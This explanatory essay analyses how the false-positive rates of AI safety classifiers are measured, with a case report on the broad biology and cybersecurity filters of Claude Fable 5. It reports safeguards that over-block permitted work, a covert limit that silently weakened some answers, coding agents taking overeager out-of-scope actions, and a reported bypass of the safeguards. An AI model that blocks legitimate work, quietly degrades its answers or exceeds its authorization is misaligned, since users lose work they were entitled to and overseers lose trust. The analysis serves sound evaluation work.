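Anthropic's Economic Index is a series of reports in which software sorts samples of conversations by task, without revealing individual transcripts. For the March report, Anthropic (2026) sampled one week of conversations from February. In that sample, 35% of conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer product, involved tasks from computer and mathematical occupations, mostly coding.

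People use ChatGPT quite differently. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports mid-2025 figures from a study by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues. Practical guidance made up 29% of messages, writing 24%, seeking information 24% and programming only 4.2%. Health questions fall under practical guidance, in a subcategory with fitness, beauty and self-care, so the figures don't show the share of medical questions alone.

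The two coding figures aren't strictly comparable, because one counts conversations and the other counts messages, and they are eight months apart. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which extends the ChatGPT figures to September 2026, excludes business accounts and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and says that the data probably underrepresent technical work. Even so, different definitions alone probably don't explain an eightfold gap. A filter that wrongly blocked 1% of coding requests and nothing else would wrongly block 0.35% of all requests with the Claude.ai mix and about 0.04% with the ChatGPT mix.

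Task mixes can also differ between one company's products. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computer and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% in Anthropic's API, the interface through which other programs call the model. Programmers were moving from the chat window to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The mix can differ even within one field. In a study of research use, data analysis made up 33.7% of Claude sessions but 48.1% of those in Claude Code, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026).

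### How quickly the mix changes

| Product and unit | Kind of use | Earlier share | Later share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, messages (to mid-2025) | Writing | 36% | 24% |
| ChatGPT, messages (to mid-2025) | Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Claude.ai, conversations (November 2025 to February 2026) | Personal use | 35% | 42% |
| Claude.ai, conversations (November 2025 to February 2026) | Coursework | 19% | 12% |

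Anthropic attributes the Claude.ai changes partly to students' winter holidays and partly to a wave of new, more casual users. New features also change the mix of tasks. OpenAI released an image generator in April 2026, and multimedia requests grew to 7.8% of ChatGPT messages, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). They made up more than a tenth of messages in Brazil and Colombia. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that individual users' tasks also become more varied, with people having tried twice as many kinds of task six months after signing up as they had at the start.

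The mix of tasks can also change within days. For its June report, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations every day instead of for one week. Personal use rose from about 35% of chats on weekdays to just under 50% on weekends. On April 14, the day before the US tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May, and two days later they had dropped sharply.

Such swings can change a filter's overall blocking rate within a week. If it blocks 0.02% of work requests and 0.1% of personal ones, the rate is 0.048% on a weekday and 0.06% on a weekend, so a developer who sets the threshold to meet a target on a few weekdays of traffic will exceed that target every Saturday. A full week of data would account for this pattern, but not for shifts that happen once a year, such as on tax day.

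### Users, conversations and tokens

The task mix also depends on whether one counts conversations or tokens. In Anthropic's June data, work conversations about building an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median work conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth of the median. If the two kinds of conversation were equally common, app building would account for roughly 15 times as many tokens as explanations.

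The task mix also looks different when we count people rather than sessions. Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 users and linked their answers to their usage. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Part of the gap arises because managers use Claude for things other than managing, and the survey doesn't represent all users. Counting API calls distorts the mix in another way, because Claude Code breaks one piece of programming into many small calls, and the sorting software may label each as a different task.

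To predict how many blocks a filter will produce, a developer should weight tasks by requests, because the filter screens requests. Estimating how many people the filter obstructs requires counting users instead. Shares of tokens are useful mainly for estimating computing costs. Using them as task weights would give long coding sessions far more influence over the setting than short medical questions.

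### How Anthropic tuned its classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company trains them on artificial examples generated from written rules about what the model may and may not discuss. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that each classifier flagged 0.1% of WildChat, which let them compare designs at the same rate of blocking ordinary chats.

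They then tested the final system on traffic to the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026, scoring real queries without affecting what users saw. The system would have refused 0.05% of queries, or 1 in 2,000, compared with 0.38%, or about 1 in 260, for the first version of the classifiers. The test period included the end-of-year holidays, when people probably do less office work and coursework, so the rate could differ at other times.

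The new system works in two stages:

1. An activation probe, which costs almost nothing to run, scores every exchange between user and model.
2. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a more capable classifier examines the exchange. The system combines the two scores and refuses only if the result is high enough.

The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which passed over 99% of those exchanges. If the probe had refused them all itself, the refusal rate would have been 110 times as high. The first stage can be oversensitive because it doesn't refuse anyone, and the second can use more computation per exchange because it sees little traffic. Anthropic puts the added computation at about 1%, compared with 23.7% for the original classifiers.

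But the two stages don't explain most of the fall in refusals. Cunningham and colleagues also rebuilt the old design and tested two intermediate ones.

| System | Refused in production | Computing cost (old design = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Old design, rebuilt | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages, without a probe | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages, with a probe | 0.050% | 3.5 |

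The rebuilt old design refused only 0.073%, which accounts for over 90% of the drop from 0.38%. Its thresholds, training and traffic may all have differed from those of the original, and nobody has separated their effects. The single-stage classifier refused slightly less than the final system did. The two-stage design clearly made it possible to provide strong protection with few refusals using little enough compute to run on all traffic.

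The table also shows how well thresholds tuned on public data carry over to production. The researchers set thresholds for the first three systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but the refusal rates in production were between a quarter and two-thirds below that target. In *Beyond AUROC*, the error was in the other direction. Public chat datasets contain more casual use than real traffic does, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). The first three systems may have refused less in production because Anthropic's traffic contains a lot of coding, which a filter for weapons questions seldom flags.

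### What an overall rate hides

The overall rate F is an average of the rates fᵢ on each task, weighted by the tasks' shares of traffic:

F = Σᵢ pᵢ fᵢ

None of the terms can be negative, so an outsider who knows only F can conclude that fᵢ is at most F/pᵢ. This limit is useful for common tasks but almost useless for rare ones. If F is 0.05%, the limits are as follows.

| Task's share of traffic | Highest possible blocking rate on that task |
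|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.05% or less | 100% |

An overall blocking rate of 0.05% could therefore mean that 5% of requests are blocked on a task that makes up 1% of traffic, and none are blocked elsewhere. If blocks were independent and spread evenly across all traffic, someone who sent 100 requests would have about a 5% chance of being blocked at least once. If they were independent but concentrated on that one task, someone who sent 100 requests for it would have a chance of over 99%.

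Cunningham and colleagues set the probe and the separate classifiers to the same 0.1% rate on WildChat, but the probe flagged more harmless science requests. Someone who compared only the WildChat rates would have thought the systems flagged such requests equally often.

An update can also block far more of a small group's requests while barely changing the overall rate, so a dashboard that tracks only the overall rate would show almost no change. Suppose coding is 90% of traffic and virology is 1%, and a filter blocks 0.06% of coding requests, 2% of virology requests and nothing else. Its overall rate is 0.074%. If an update cuts the coding rate to 0.02% and triples the virology rate to 6%, the overall rate becomes 0.078%.

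A developer who sets a threshold by its overall flag rate is therefore tuning it to typical traffic, intentionally or not. A blocked virology request counts the same toward the allowed rate as a blocked cookery request, and each task influences the threshold in proportion to its share of requests. This is close to the average rule, but that rule would also count misses and weight each error by the harm it does.

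Anthropic kept the average rate of wrongful blocks low across ordinary chats, but judged protection by how well each system resisted experts seeking weapons information. This prioritizes the most dangerous subject when counting misses and gives very little weight to scientists who work near that subject when counting wrongful blocks. That may still be the right balance if a miss could contribute to mass deaths. But a developer can only judge that by measuring how often the filter blocks those scientists, which the overall rate of 0.05% doesn't show.

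### Classifiers that approve agents' actions

Developers can also measure errors in coding agents. An agent such as Claude Code runs commands on a user's computer, some of which could delete files or leak data. The user can approve each command or let a classifier decide, which Claude Code calls auto mode. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records that by November 2026 interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode. Users can add their own rules, but the default serves every kind of programming.

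Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the error rates of the auto mode classifier, which also has two stages. The first is a quick check that leans toward blocking. Anything it flags gets a slower check, in which the model reasons before deciding.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
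|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action goes beyond what the user authorized, such as deleting shared code branches after a request to clean up. The slower check cut wrongful blocks by a factor of about 20 but more than doubled the rate of missed overeager actions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

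A blocking rate depends heavily on its denominator. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto-review, OpenAI's equivalent for Codex, and gives an illustration in which an agent takes 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stay inside a sandbox, a restricted area where they need no approval. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and rejects 7, which is about 1% of the actions it saw, or 0.07% of all actions. Counting sessions gives a higher figure again. At Gusto, which uses Claude Code's auto mode, about 10% of sessions included at least one denial, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

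A wrongful block also does less harm with an agent than in a chat, because the agent receives the classifier's reason and usually tries another way. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of rejections. Claude Code hands control back to the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

These overall rates are low, but the rates on particular tasks are very high. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran three agents on 128 operations tasks, such as canceling jobs and deleting old files, and on banking and messaging tasks in which an attacker had planted instructions.

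| Agent | Authorized actions blocked: operations | Authorized actions blocked: banking and messaging | Out-of-scope actions approved: operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 37% | 12% | 54% |
| Codex | 10% | 0.7% | 93% |
| Qwen Code | 31% | 13% | 80% |

Claude Code's checker blocked authorized operations actions at about 90 times the 0.4% rate that Anthropic measured on its employees' traffic. Both figures can be right if such actions are rare in that traffic. The benchmark is also harder than ordinary work. Most of its out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the material the agent had read, so no checker could have applied them. When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules to the requests, the checkers blocked only 2% to 3% of authorized actions and approved 8% to 26% of out-of-scope ones. The samples are small. The smallest had 24 out-of-scope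 actions for one agent, and repeated runs on those 24 gave 10, 13 and 16 misses.

One of their experiments shows the danger of tracking a single error rate. When they replaced Claude Code's checking model with a stronger one, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but wrongful blocks on the banking and messaging tasks rose from 23 to 134 out of 224. The new model had refused to do the second, slower check at all, and Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a block.

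### People who leave

When a safeguard keeps blocking people's work, they may go elsewhere, and their requests disappear from the statistics. In the example where a filter blocks 5% of requests on a task with 1% of traffic, the overall blocking rate would fall from 0.05% to about 0.025% if half the people who do that task gave up. A company could easily mistake this for an improvement, even though the filter has not changed.

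Departures also distort the task mix. If half of a task's users leave and the developer measures the mix again and reapplies the average rule, wrongful blocks on that task count half as much, so the strict setting looks less harmful than when the developer chose it. Determined attackers have more reason than ordinary users to keep trying, so the task's base rate may also rise, which makes a strict setting look even better.

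Public data can't show how large this effect is. Anthropic's March report found that people who had used Claude for at least six months had more successful conversations than newer users. But Anthropic acknowledges a survivorship bias, because people who signed up a year earlier and then quit aren't in the data. OpenAI's study of how use broadens over time excludes banned users and people who sent no messages for 28 days after creating an account.

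There is better evidence that users turn safeguards off. In 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Trębacz and colleagues describe frustrated Codex users who switch to Full Access mode, where the sandbox no longer limits the agent. Much of their frustration came from constant requests for manual approval rather than wrongful blocks, but the statistical effect is the same because the classifier doesn't screen what these users do.

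Retries, by contrast, can inflate the measured blocking rate, because someone who is blocked may send the same request again and each attempt counts. If every blocked user tried three times and was blocked each time, a true rate of 0.05% would appear as nearly 0.15%. A developer can correct for this by counting repeated attempts as one.

A silent run avoids both reactions to the new filter because nobody knows about it, but its data still leave out people whom an earlier filter drove away. To find out whether blocks make people leave, a company could compare how often users return after a first wrongful block with how often similar users return without one. Only the company has the records to do this.

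### Missing labels

Someone has to judge a request to know whether blocking it was wrongful. Anthropic's announcement describes 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused, which is a flag rate. The flag rate is close to the false-positive rate if harmful queries are very rare. If 1 query in 10,000 were harmful, correct refusals could make up at most 0.01% of traffic, so at least four-fifths of the refusals would be wrongful. The flag rate doesn't measure how many harmful queries get through.

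Developers of coding agents have tried to use people's own decisions as labels. OpenAI measured Auto-review's approval rate on actions that users had approved. But users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests, and often seem to do so by reflex. In an experiment for Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and were shown a clearly dangerous command in place of one they were supposed to review. Only 13.6% of them rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual. Still, if approval counts as proof that an action was harmless, a classifier's correct decision to block a dangerous action will often be counted as a false positive.

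Real examples of dangerous actions are scarce because an agent has to attempt something harmful in a real session, and someone has to notice and record it. Anthropic had only 52 for this reason. OpenAI's internal traffic contained too few dangerous actions, so it used artificial cases, and Auto-review caught 90.3% of the overeager actions in those cases. Artificial cases can be made in large numbers, but their makers decide what a dangerous action looks like, and real ones may be harder to recognize.

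The shortage affects misses more than wrongful blocks. If a system flags 0.05% of 10 million requests, it blocks 5,000, and experts could label a good part of those and sort them by task to see which users bear the wrongful blocks. Finding the misses would require searching the other 9,995,000 requests.

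## A case report: the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 in 2026

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it chose one setting for the general public that was much stricter on biology and cybersecurity than on most other subjects. Over the next three months it tightened the setting once and loosened it twice, and explained why each time. Most of the figures come from Anthropic, and several are relative changes in rates it hasn't published.

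### The launch setting

Anthropic launched two versions of the same model. Fable 5 went to the public, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of vetted organizations. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for both versions, Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards had the same two-stage design as the newer Constitutional Classifiers.

When the safeguards blocked a request in one of Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead. Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Fable 5's safeguards blocked most requests about biology and chemistry, a broad range of offensive cybersecurity work, and suspected attempts at distillation, which means training a competing model on Claude's answers.

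All public users got this setting, but its effect varied by subject. A novelist would have talked to Fable 5 nearly all the time, while a molecular biologist would mostly have talked to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Some press reports gave a figure of 0.05% of queries, which does not appear in Anthropic's launch post. That figure probably comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who measured it on traffic to a different model, using an earlier system that covered only weapons questions.

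The system card also reports that Fable 5 refused only 0.01% of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects through the API, and 0.49% with the Claude.ai system prompt. But model switching was active in this test, so a biology question that Opus 4.8 answered probably didn't count as a refusal. A developer can therefore report that its model refuses almost no harmless prompts while sending most questions in a field to a weaker model.

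### Anthropic's argument for a broad filter

Anthropic defended the breadth of the filter in its launch post and again in August. Its argument has five premises:

1. Without safeguards, the model would give serious help to people planning cyberattacks or biological weapons.
2. Legitimate and harmful requests in these fields often look alike, so a narrow filter would let dangerous ones through.
3. Determined attackers will try to get around the filter, so it must cover more than the clearly harmful requests.
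4. Building a more precise filter would take weeks or months, and nobody outside the vetted group could use the model in the meantime.
5. A user whose request the filter blocks still gets an answer from a capable model.

Anthropic concluded that it should release the model at once with a broad filter and narrow the filter later.

The evidence that the model would help attackers is strongest in cybersecurity. In a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 without safeguards wrote a working attack in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. The evidence on biology depends more on judgment. In one exercise, six biologists with doctorates each worked with an AI specialist to plan how to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Two of the three teams with generalist biologists did better than all three teams with plant-disease specialists. There were only six teams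 and all of them used the model, so the exercise can't show precisely how much the model contributed. Anthropic judged that the model could not replace world-leading experts in weapons development but could significantly help a well-resourced group.

The claim that harmless and harmful work look alike is hard to dispute. Anthropic points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and that scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom.

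Tests also suggest that the new safeguards were much harder to get around. An automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short cyberattack tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 under its own safeguards. Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute still got answers to single harmful questions within hours, and some help with multi-step attacks after about two more days. The comparison with Opus 4.8 doesn't show how much of the protection came from the filter's breadth, because Fable 5's classifiers were also new in other ways.

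Anthropic released a narrower biology filter on August 7, about two months after launch, which fits its estimate of the delay. If waiting was the only alternative, the case for launching was strong. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the practical alternative to being sent to Opus 5% of the time was to use Opus all the time. A biologist would have had Opus either way, and everyone else got a better model sooner.

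If Fable 5 improves a session by 1 unit over Opus 4.8 and 5% of sessions fall back, the average gain is 0.95 units. A narrower filter with fallback in 1% of sessions would raise it to 0.99. For the average user, the gain from launching with the broad filter instead of waiting is about 24 times the extra gain from launching with the narrow one. But a biologist whose every session falls back under the broad filter gains nothing from that launch, and might gain a full unit per session with the narrow filter.

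The argument's weak point is therefore its assumption that no narrower filter was safe enough in June. Anthropic explained why it had lost confidence in its old, narrow biology filter but published no estimate of how much more misuse a filter of intermediate breadth would have allowed. Anthropic's reasoning resembles Hodges and Lehmann's compromise and depends just as much on where the chooser caps the worst loss.

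### Users who met the filter

People who asked ordinary questions about health or security noticed the filter quickly. For *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026), a Business Insider reporter asked Fable 5 about the types of cancer and about how misinformation about cancer spreads online, and the app switched to Opus 4.8. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* calls the over-blocking of biology a running joke and reports that some sessions stopped mid-task.

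Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, told the trade publication CSO that the filter had redirected his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. CSO wrote that, if broader testing confirmed this, the classifiers might be detecting the topic of cybersecurity instead of distinguishing attackers from defenders. Lee's report reflects only one person's initial testing, but it is consistent with Campbell and colleagues' finding that older models often refused defenders.

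Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. Anthropic had told Axios in June that it was starting conservatively and would improve the safeguards over time.

Outside testers measured much higher rates than Anthropic's 5% because their tests contained more science and security questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collects several of their results.

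| Requests | Share that Fable 5 refused or handed to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's early usage data, by session | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, by task | About 8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, by question | 9% |
| Agents' Last Exam, by task | About 35% |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

Anthropic's 5% and the 8% from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, are both fallback rates for the same product before its June suspension. Neither is the true rate, because each applies to one mix of tasks. The Artificial Analysis index combines ten tests of economically useful work, and most of the fallbacks there were on science questions. The units also differ, since a session can contain many requests.

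Results from Vals AI, another testing company, show how an average can hide the effect. When Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure instead of letting Opus 4.8 answer, Fable 5's overall score barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score dropped from 93.18% to 55.56%. If Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions about as accurately as Fable 5 answered the rest, Fable 5 must have refused about 40% of them.

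As another safeguard, Anthropic required all traffic to Fable 5 to be stored for 30 days, regardless of task, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests and partly to find false positives. The ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps a secret set of test questions, declined to run its verified evaluations on those terms.

### A softer kind of block

Fallback changes both quantities in the threshold formula, p > F / (F + H). The loss from a wrongful block, F, is now only the difference between Fable 5's answer and Opus 4.8's. The harm from a miss, H, is the extra harm someone can do with Fable 5 instead of Opus 4.8. Suppose a legitimate user loses 1 unit from an outright refusal and 0.1 from a fallback, and the extra harm is 99. Fallback then lowers the best threshold from 1% to about 0.1%. A developer with a good fallback model can therefore reasonably block requests that it would have answered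 if refusal were the only alternative.

This works only if the fallback model is good for legitimate work but much less useful for misuse. The Firefox results suggest that Opus 4.8 was much less useful for writing attacks. But if a biologist needs the same abilities that make Fable 5 dangerous, Opus 4.8 is a poor substitute, and a wrongful block takes away nearly all of the newer model's advantage.

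A fallback can also affect more than one answer. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the app stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Switching back may trigger another fallback, because the original request is still in the conversation. The classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so a user can lose access to Fable in the middle of a long job because of a document someone else wrote.

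In Anthropic's API, fallback is off by default. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the program that sent it receives a refusal unless its developer has set up another model to answer instead. The same classifier decision can therefore lead to a slightly worse answer in the app and a failed task in someone else's software.

Even in the app, it is hard to measure how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed without fallback. Fable 5 and the fallback model together passed 17.6% of the tasks where the safeguards intervened. But these were different tasks, so some of the gap may be because science tasks are harder.

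### Hidden limits on AI development

At launch, Fable 5 also had a safeguard that limited its help with a narrow range of work on advanced language models, such as designing the systems that train them. Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up competitors that were building equally dangerous models without similar protections. Affected users got a less capable response, with no notice and no fallback. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations, according to jc-aiwiki, a wiki that summarizes the original system card. If those organizations sent 0.1% of all traffic, as many as 30% of their requests could have been affected.

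Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported the day after launch that AI researchers and developers had accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage". Anthropic then made the safeguard visible, with a notice and a fallback to Opus 4.8 like the ones for biology and cybersecurity. In its explanation, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, Anthropic said that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, so Anthropic had expected to launch quickly with very few false positives. It now called the hidden safeguard "the wrong tradeoff".

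Keeping blocks secret may well allow a narrower filter, but users who don't know about a block can't appeal, rephrase the request or switch to another model. The developer also receives no complaints, which are its easiest way to learn about wrongful blocks. Anthropic hasn't published how many more requests the visible version affects.

### The suspension and a stricter classifier

On June 12, the US government applied export controls to both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The order required Anthropic to block foreign nationals' access. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

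Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor. Several weaker models could find the software flaws that the researchers had reported Fable 5 finding, and every model Anthropic tested could match the most serious output. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Anthropic gave no figure for this increase. But coding made up a large share of its traffic, so a small rise in wrongful blocks there could affect more people than a large rise in virology. AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* reports that Fable 5 scored about 10 points lower on one benchmark than it had in June, with the largest drop on tasks that involve monitoring running software. Fallbacks may explain the drop, but one benchmark isn't enough to establish that.

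The suspension also shows that a miss can harm a developer's business even if it gives attackers nothing new. According to Anthropic, this one exposed no abilities unique to Fable 5, yet all users lost access to the model for nearly three weeks. A developer that expects such a reaction has a commercial reason to block more than the direct danger justifies.

### The safety margin and four kinds of security work

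After the suspension, Anthropic explained in more detail why it used a safety margin, which it had made much larger for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch. The margin allows for classifier errors, since a dangerous request that scores a little too low is still blocked. It also limits the damage from weak attacks, because someone who gets slightly past the classifier may reach only the nearly harmless requests inside the margin, not the dangerous ones further in.

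Anthropic distinguishes minor bypasses from universal ones, which unlock a whole class of harmful behavior. A wider margin helps against narrow attacks but does little against a universal bypass.

In July, Anthropic published the four categories of security work that its classifiers are trained to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in July |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all |
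| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, log analysis, incident response | Allow, though the safety margin catches some |

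A penetration test is an authorized attack that checks a system's defenses, and Anthropic acknowledges that such tests are everyday work for security professionals. Whether a test is legitimate depends on who is doing it and with whose permission, which a classifier can't reliably judge from a request. Defenders even use some prohibited techniques regularly, such as evading detection software.

The categories help sort the complaints. When a penetration tester gets Opus instead of Fable, the policy is working as intended, so a more accurate classifier wouldn't help. Incident response is on the benign list, so the redirections Lee reported in June were mistakes by the standard Anthropic published in July. Scanning a public system falls between these cases, because Anthropic doesn't consider it very dangerous but blocks much of it to catch more of the high-risk requests that resemble it.

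The rule on finding flaws was particularly hard to apply because whether a request was high-risk depended on whether other models could find the flaw, which may be unknown until someone has found it.

### Biology in August

On August 7, Anthropic announced that it had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing across its products. It had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should block, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 could now help people interpret lab results, understand symptoms and study biology, and give healthcare workers more support. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to an older model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic said this meant Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

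Anthropic described the August change as a reduction in false positives, but at launch it had blocked almost all biology on purpose. Part of the improvement therefore came from deciding to allow everyday questions, and part may have come from recognizing them more accurately. To separate the two, an outsider would need to know whether the new classifier missed dangerous requests more often than the old one did. Anthropic said only that it had checked that the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research.

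It is also unclear which blocks fell by 85%. In August, Anthropic applied the figure to all biology-related fallbacks. If that is right and professional research stayed blocked, such research accounted for at most 15% of the earlier fallbacks, and at least 85% were on questions that Anthropic now thinks Fable 5 can answer. But in September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applied the same figure to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If such requests had made up half of the earlier fallbacks, an 85% reduction in them would have cut the total by 42.5%.

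### Cybersecurity in September

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1 with looser cybersecurity safeguards. It said the new safeguards produced 60% fewer false positives and that Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. The two claims differ slightly, because interventions include correct blocks as well as wrongful ones.

Part of the reduction came from a policy change. Fable 5.1 could look for security flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software, but it still couldn't write exploits. The filter still blocked searches for flaws in compiled programs, whose source code may not be available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 explains that defenders more often work with source code and attackers with compiled programs. A classifier can detect which of the two a user has supplied, so this distinction should be easier to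 apply than the July one.

Anthropic hasn't published how much of the 60% came from permitting these searches. The table shows how much the remaining interventions must have fallen, depending on how many of the old ones the policy change removed.

| Share of old interventions that the policy change removed | Reduction in the remaining interventions |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 40% | 33% |
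| 60% | 0% |

Security workers benefit whether the policy changes or the classifier improves, but the two changes are different kinds of evidence. If the policy change removed 60% of the old interventions, the classifier may not have improved at all.

The policy change itself was reasonable on Anthropic's evidence. In a test on open-source software, the unprotected version of the new model found a flaw in 78.7% of trials. Opus 5, which the public could already use to search source code, found one in 79.4%, so blocking Fable 5.1 from the same work would have prevented little extra harm. The new model was much better at writing exploits, earning the top score on 17 targets compared with 4 for Opus 5, and Anthropic continued to block that work.

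There is also some evidence of better precision. Anthropic had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions from two older models' security-related traffic. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5. Anthropic's policy had always allowed defensive work, so permitting searches for flaws doesn't explain this result. A more lenient threshold could explain it, but Fable 5.1 also caught essentially all the harmful security requests in a test set. However, a test that a classifier passes completely can't reveal a small rise in misses, and Anthropic reported the result for all categories together.

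Fable 5.1 still blocked more defensive work than Opus 5 did. Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for it because it was better at attacks.

### The safeguards under Fable 5.2

The safeguards still covered the same main subjects after the release of Fable 5.2. Anthropic's help page gives a single description of the safeguards for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2.

| Kind of request | What usually happens |
|---|---|
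| Offensive cybersecurity, such as writing exploits or malware | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Much dual-use biology, such as virology, toxicology and drug design | Opus 5 answers |
| A narrow set of work on developing advanced language models | Opus 5 answers |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | No model answers |

Fable 5.2 can help with routine security work, but Anthropic tells users to expect high fallback rates. Anthropic still advises against using the Fable models for professional biology research. It offers verified users looser safeguards through separate programs.

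In the app, a user can turn off automatic switching. A blocked request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the request or send it to another model. When a classifier blocks a request before Fable has written anything, Anthropic still charges the customer if the reason was biology, distillation or AI development, but not if it was cybersecurity. Anthropic says it charges to disrupt coordinated attacks, and that false-positive rates were lowest in the categories where it charges. This implies that wrongful blocks were still more common in cybersecurity in September, although Anthropic doesn't give the rates.

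### Missing measurements

Anthropic hasn't published miss rates for separate tasks. The closest figure in the launch system card comes from a test of writing exploits, in which the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts. They did so after an average of 27 turns, so the figure doesn't show how many harmful steps the model completed first. It also covers only one kind of security work. There is no equivalent figure for virology or toxicology, where Anthropic was most worried about rare catastrophes.

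There is also no estimate of the harm that the broad filter prevented. Making one would require knowing how many people tried to misuse Fable 5, how many would have succeeded with it, and how many succeeded anyway with Opus or a competitor's model. Even a very small effect could justify the broad filter. Suppose it caused 300,000 more wrongful fallbacks than a narrower one, each doing 1 unit of harm, and that a biological attack would do 10 billion units of harm. The broad filter would be worth using if it reduced the chance of such an attack by at least 0.003 percentage points. Nobody could detect a change that small in usage data, so the choice depended on Anthropic's judgment about the threat.

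A comparison group would have made some other effects measurable. All public users got the same filter, and several things besides its strictness changed between June and September, including the fallback model, the mix of users and Fable itself. Anthropic could run an old and a new classifier silently on the same traffic or, to see how users react, give similar users different safety margins for a while. Different margins would be hard to justify for virology but much easier to justify for debugging and other work that Anthropic already considers benign.

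## Separate settings for different users and tasks

A developer can also use different thresholds for different tasks, or loosen the safeguards for users whose identity and purpose it has checked. Fable 5's public safeguards were already much stricter on biology and cybersecurity than on other subjects.

### A setting for each task

In the example with three tasks, suppose the developer uses the loose setting for coding and general biology and the strict one for virology. The average loss per 1,000 requests is then

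0.90 × 1 + 0.09 × 4 + 0.01 × 30 = 1.56

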